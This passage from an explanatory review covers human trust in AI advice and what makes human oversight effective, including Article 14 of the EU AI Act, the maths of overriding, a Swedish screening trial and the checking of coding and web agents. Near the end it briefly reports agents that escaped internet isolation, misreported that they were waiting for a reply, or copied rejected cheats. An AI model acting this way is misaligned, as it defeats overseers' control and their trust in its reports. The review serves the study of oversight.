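Openness about bias clearly did best on the thesis's own measure, but it raised the share of good choices by only 2.5 points over the basic explanation. Most of the improvement on the measure came from people whose beliefs now matched their good choices, where before they had often chosen well while believing the opposite. Calibrated trust therefore improved, but reliance changed little. The explanations that disclosed uncertainty produced the highest trust ratings but hardly any gain in appropriate trust.

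Admitting bias may work because it gives people a specific reason to doubt a specific answer. Someone who knows curries well can decide to trust her own guess over the AI's when she learns that the AI relied on labels from people who may not know the dish. A general statement that the AI may be biased wouldn't tell her which guesses to reject.

People who are generally inclined to trust AI may need more help than this. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that they made more unfair decisions when they worked with a biased model. They were also less likely to notice indirect bias, in which other facts about an applicant stood in for the applicant's sex.

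### Practice and feedback

The calorie experiment also shows how trust changes after errors. The AI was wrong in rounds 5, 8, 12 and 13, and participants learned the correct answer each time. Their trust, on a 0–100 scale, fell by about 15 points after a single error and about 35 points after two in a row. The AI had been right in 9 of 11 rounds (82%) before the two consecutive errors and 9 of 13 (69%) after them. Trust that matched this overall record would have fallen by about 13 points, so people seem to have given the latest errors far too much weight. Appropriate trust dropped after the first error in all four groups and recovered slowly after each error.

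People may need feedback to learn when to trust an AI. The people who rated skin-lesion predictions never found out which ones were correct, and their trust became no better calibrated over the 15 cases. The quiz players saw their scores and learned which AIs were reliable. Over the tournament, the share of wrong answers on questions that people and AIs discussed together fell from 28% to 18%. Some of this improvement may have come from the knockout stage, which removed weaker teams.

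Quiz teams could also mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing this than they would have by letting their AIs play throughout. Teams learned from experience which AIs to distrust, but 73% of the decisions to mute came later than ideal, often after the AI had already lost the team points.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) treats working with AI as a skill separate from the ability to solve problems alone. On average, people's performance rose by 16 percentage points with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and by 24 points with GPT-4o. The paper attributes success to getting useful help from the model, checking its errors and relying on it to the right degree. If this is a skill, training could improve it, but a short introduction is probably not enough, because the information people received before the skin-lesion task had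 little effect.

### Whether people and AI do better together

If these methods worked well, people with AI should outperform both people alone and AI alone. The best-known meta-analysis of this question, published by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in 2024, combined the results of many experiments. It found that people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the analysis, which covered 106 experiments and found losses on decisions but gains in creating content. The combination beat both people alone and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

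The same researchers have since had AI agents search for new experiments, select them and extract the results, in a project that updates itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report results from 420 papers on generative AI, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. They measure differences in standard deviations, a unit for how much scores usually vary:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
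|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 2026 figures mean that people with AI would score about 5 points higher than people alone, and 3.5 points lower than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average may not apply to a particular job. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the AI agents' work.

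Human-AI teams had a larger advantage over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not report such a link when teams are compared with whichever does better alone, the people or the AI. This would make sense if explanations mainly persuade people to follow an AI that is better than they are. Teams did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may help because people decide once who should do what, instead of deciding whether to accept each answer. But these are only correlations, and experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

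### Lay people on artificial tasks

Most of the evidence comes from crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments. In almost half of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, so these experiments may underestimate how much a doctor would benefit.

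Experts may also make different mistakes. The 23 experienced quiz players, who knew their subject and wanted to win, failed to use an AI's correct answer in 3.9% of cases and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one in only 1.7%. A warning that reduced their reliance on AI could have made them perform worse. The doctors in *Adjust for Trust* responded to adaptive explanations much as lay people did, which is encouraging, but their patients were imaginary, so their mistakes could not harm anyone.

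The AI's error rate in these experiments is also artificial. In the studies of factual questions, LSAT questions and medical questions, about half of the advice was wrong, which gave participants frequent reasons to doubt it. If a scan program makes one mistake in every 50 scans, a doctor who checks them all will find nothing wrong 49 times for each error she catches. A reminder or a ten-second pause that works in a 20-minute experiment may do little after she has encountered it a thousand times.

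## Human oversight: what makes it work

A hospital that wants a doctor to catch one mistake in every 50 scans has to decide when she looks, what she sees and what she may do about it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a Dagstuhl seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this standard, a hospital's oversight doesn't work if somebody signs off every scan but no patient is better off.

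### Approving, watching and reviewing

The main arrangements differ in when a person gets involved:

| Arrangement | In the hospital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | A doctor accepts or rejects every mark before it affects a patient. | It takes time, and approval can become a habit. |
| Watching and stepping in | The program sorts scans by urgency, and a doctor can change the order or switch it off. | She has to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong. |
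| Setting aims and reviewing totals | A committee decides which patients' scans the program may read, then checks its error rates every month. | Patients may come to harm before the totals reveal a problem. |

Some problems show up only when someone reviews many decisions together. Suppose an AI system misses 5% of tumours in men and 10% in women. A doctor who sees 20 men and 20 women with tumours in a year will see about one missed tumour among the men and two among the women, which could easily be chance. A safety officer who reviews 1,000 men and 1,000 women with tumours will find about 50 missed among the men and 100 among the women, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance.

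Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight. In their example, a radiologist corrects a wrong output for one patient, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns in the errors, and a governance committee restricts the program to certain groups of patients. But adding overseers does not always make a system safer. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they noticed that each might leave the work to the other.

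### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which will first apply in December 2027, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, they must enable overseers to:

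- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

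These duties mostly concern design and staffing. A provider can supply an override button and a warning about automation bias without showing how often overseers press the button when they should. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, which leaves it unclear what they should measure an output against. In hiring, for example, the provider's idea of fairness may differ from the employer's, and the Act doesn't settle which one the overseer must apply. It is hard to prove that automation bias distorted a decision if nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

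### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that a human overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have the causal power to change what the system does or what follows from it. She must have epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the system, the situation and the consequences of stepping in. She must have the self-control to direct her own attention and actions. And she must have fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk and will make the effort. How much power and knowledge she needs depends on the setting.

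Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into practical questions. Does any sign of the error reach the overseer? Does she notice it and interpret it correctly? Is she able to act, and is there anything useful she can do in time? A weakness at any step limits how many errors she can correct. Suppose 80% of errors leave a visible sign, and she notices 70% of those signs, understands 90% of the ones she notices, and corrects 80% of the errors she understands. Each rate is fairly high, but she will correct only about 40% of all errors (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8).

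In its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, describes real cases in which one of the conditions was missing. Advisers in Polish job centres could formally change how an algorithm classified unemployed people, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was reportedly watching a television show. Australian welfare staff were supposed to review debt notices from an automated system known as Robodebt, but their targets were based on the number of notices, and many went out without a proper check.

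The supervisor's report lists 12 false assumptions about oversight:

- About the technology: systems will meet only the conditions their designers planned for, and will hand over control in unusual cases.
- About people and machines together: automation doesn't influence human judgment; a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it; operators have the authority to decide and working controls for overriding the system; people and machines do better together; explanations improve oversight; oversight can make up for a system's faults.
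- About operators: they know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions.

The belief that oversight can make up for a system's faults may be the most harmful, because it gives developers a reason to test less. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. According to the supervisor, the system's providers relied on oncologists to catch these errors, but many lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

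### When oversight adds errors

An overseer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases and the overseer corrects 40% of its errors. In 10,000 cases, the system makes 500 errors and she corrects 200. If she also wrongly overrides more than 200 of the 9,500 correct outputs, or 2.1%, the two together make more errors than the system alone. In general, with an error rate *e*, a share *c* of errors that she corrects and a share *w* of correct outputs that she spoils, oversight lowers the error rate only if:

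*w* < *e* × *c* / (1 − *e*)

The limit gets stricter as the system improves:

| AI error rate | Errors in 10,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Highest tolerable share of correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 0.04% |

An overseer who corrects 40% of a system's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs can make the results better or worse, depending on how often the system errs. Over 10,000 outputs, she reduces the errors from 500 to 395 if the system errs 5% of the time. If it errs 1% of the time, she increases them from 100 to 159 with the same skill and care. She may also become less careful with the more accurate system, since people find it hard to keep watching for rare errors.

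The condition means that more than half of her overrides must be right. This is too strict when errors differ in seriousness. If a missed tumour does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary second scan, a doctor who overrides the program to order more scans does more good than harm as long as more than one override in 11 is right. With a 1% error rate, she could then wrongly override up to 4% of correct outputs.

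Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, pointed out in 1983 that companies install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Operators may also lose skill once the machine does the work they used to practise on. Someone overseeing a very accurate system therefore probably needs information the system lacks, such as the result of another test or what the patient said in conversation.

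### Overseers and unfair advice

People often defend human oversight as protection against discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals earned more when the people they chose did more sums or repaid more.

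About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned the generic AI group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference to how often the professionals followed each AI, and they did not follow either very often. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice.

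The AIs had little influence, but it was enough to change who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those who had the fair AI still favoured Germans but showed no preference for women, while those who had the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals' own stated preferences affected their choices about equally in every group. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as reluctance to follow algorithms rather than automation bias. Either way, the overseers weakened good and bad advice to the same degree instead of filtering out the bad.

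The professionals earned nothing for treating people equally, and in the researchers' tests the generic AIs predicted performance with about 91% accuracy, against 84.5% for the fair ones. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to discrimination when fairness isn't rewarded, which may well be the usual situation at work. In later interviews and workshops, 13 participants put their employers' interests above their own views of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

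In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people online to predict the behaviour of criminal defendants, with or without a risk score from an algorithm. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the algorithm's. Seeing the scores also led them to predict higher risks for black defendants and lower risks for white ones. An audit of the algorithm by itself would miss this, because the difference arose from how people used the scores. The participants were not judges, who might use the scores differently.

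### A screening programme that improved

The strongest evidence in favour of combining people and AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. For half of the women, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the usual procedure. For the other half, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. These radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks.

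Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without increasing false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, although this difference could be due to chance. In interim results, radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

In a 2023 laboratory study that the data protection supervisor cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became much less accurate, whatever their experience. The trial's result differs but doesn't contradict this one, because the trial measured what happened to women over a whole screening round, with the AI's mistakes as rare as they are in practice. It also compared the new procedure with the old one rather than with error-free reading.

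The trial's design also directed the radiologists' time to where it was most likely to matter. The break-even calculation shows why this can help. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and 80 of them fall among 1,000 cases that it can identify as risky. An overseer who corrects 40% of errors can wrongly override up to about 3.5% of the correct outputs among the risky cases before she adds more errors than she removes. Among the other 9,000 cases, her limit is about 0.09%. The Swedish system scored the risk of cancer rather than the risk of its own error, so the comparison isn't exact, but for both kinds of risk a second look is more useful where problems are common.

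The trial found that one or two radiologists with AI did better than two without it. Because no group used AI alone, the trial doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, or whether they sometimes overruled it when it was right. Health services may not need this information to decide whether to adopt the procedure, but anyone citing the trial as proof that oversight corrects AI does need it.

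### Checking the work of agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps before it produces a result, so its overseer has to check what it did as well as what it concluded. A mammogram, by contrast, is a single image, and researchers have spent years studying how to read one. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Much of the developers' oversight took place before the agent started, when they set limits on it and planned the task with it. They then watched it work and reviewed the result. Reviewing was difficult, and some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

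*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether a better display would help people check an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed. The agent's record of its steps was available, but people found it long and repetitive.

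The researchers then tried shorter summaries. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised 39% of wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%, though the tasks differed and the groups were tiny. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can visit the right website and still misread the page, and a flowchart of its steps may not reveal the mistake.

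The last study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it and 35 of 48 with the old one. They also identified errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6, perhaps because the rows of green ticks reassured them.

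*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that shows where checking fails. In it, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the required tests did not detect. The instructions had warned that these tests covered only basic functions. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Anyone who tried a charge with an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

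There were 71 usable attempts at the tasks with hidden defects:

| How far people got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28 of 71 (39%). Almost everyone checked something, but many only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. In 79% of the attempts that missed the defect, people rated their confidence at four or five out of five. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on successful attempts and 5.8 on failed ones. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

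Feedback may have helped. People fixed 28% of hidden defects before seeing how their first three solutions had done and 51% afterwards, though practice could also explain the gain. A visible failure seemed to have a shorter effect. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence at most, but it fits what people said in interviews, that they quickly stop looking closely once an agent succeeds.

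Evidence from a real company seems more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. If oversight had collapsed, that share would probably have risen. But developers reverse a change only after they notice a problem, and people tend not to notice the kind of defects used in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. With twice as many changes, a constant share also means about twice as many faulty changes to deal with.

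### Stopping agents, and checking them with AI

Real power to intervene includes the power to stop a system, as Article 14 requires, but a stop can be too slow. OpenAI took two and a half hours to halt the agent that got past its isolation from the internet in September 2026. In that time, an agent that acts every two seconds could take 4,500 actions. The company's new halt takes 35 seconds, enough time for about 17 actions at the same rate.

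However, a person has to order the halt. In the September incident, up to 18 minutes passed before a person began to investigate, enough time for 540 such actions. Most of the remaining delay therefore comes before the order, so faster detection would now help more than a faster halt. Where even seconds are too long, the system needs an automatic fallback, such as the shields that brake a car.

Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague where some files were. It renamed an account in the company's chat system, sent its question to the wrong person and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Halting the agent, or returning it to an earlier state, would have left the account with the wrong name. It makes sense to require a person's approval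 for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse, and to let the agent do the rest without asking. Some agents already work this way, including the one Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied.

People can't read everything that fast agents produce, so companies increasingly have other AI models do the first check. Suppose a group of agents takes 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A person who has time to review 209 actions a day, chosen at random, will come across a harmful one about once every five days. If an AI checker flags 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, it will flag nine harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, which the person can review in the same time. If she recognises two thirds of the harmful actions it flags, she will catch six of the ten.

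Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The original error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The analysis suggests that independent AI judges reading this evidence could have caught most of the failures. The study didn't test such judges, though, and a sample of failed runs can't show how many false alarms they would raise in successful ones.

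An AI checker also needs oversight. If it comes from the same developer as the agent, the two may miss the same errors. Catching a bad action also doesn't necessarily contain its effects. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats that a reviewer had already rejected. A company can measure how well its checker and its staff work together by adding known errors to a test run and counting how many they catch.

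### Blame and the right to object

Some critics think oversight mainly protects companies and governments. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the overseer a "moral crumple zone", because the overseer absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Ben Green, who also worked on the risk-score experiment, argued in 2022 that rules requiring oversight can make things worse by letting governments use flawed algorithms as long as somebody is nominally in charge. He would require agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

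It is unfair to blame an overseer who could not have prevented the harm. As *Don't blame me* (2026) explains, people are usually responsible for an outcome only if their actions helped to cause it and they understood the situation well enough. In its experiment on a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. A doctor who has 20 seconds per scan and whose manager questions every override is in much the same position. The data protection supervisor recommends that investigators ask why the system gave an operator more alerts than she could handle, instead of why she missed one.

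The case for oversight rests on more than error rates. EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made by automated processing alone. One reason for oversight is dignity, because someone who loses a benefit or a job may reasonably want another person to consider her circumstances. Another is the chance to contest the decision, since she may have an explanation the program can't record, such as a year away from work to care for her father. A person or an organisation can also be made to justify a decision and correct it, which a program can't. Someone could accept a slightly higher error rate in return for these things, but an official who approves the program's output without reading her file provides none of them.

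Reviewing decisions when people object may serve these values better than approving every decision in advance. It also makes the overseer's task easier. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. If half the people it wrongs appeal, along with 2% of everyone else, there are 248 appeals, of which 50, or 20%, concern real errors. An overseer who corrects 40% of those errors could wrongly reverse up to 10% of the correct decisions she reviews before her mistakes outnumbered her corrections. If she reviewed all 10,000 decisions and corrected the same share of errors, that limit would be 0.4%. She also hears facts that the system never had. But appeals help only people who know that something has gone wrong, and a patient whose tumour the program missed has no reason to complain until she falls ill.
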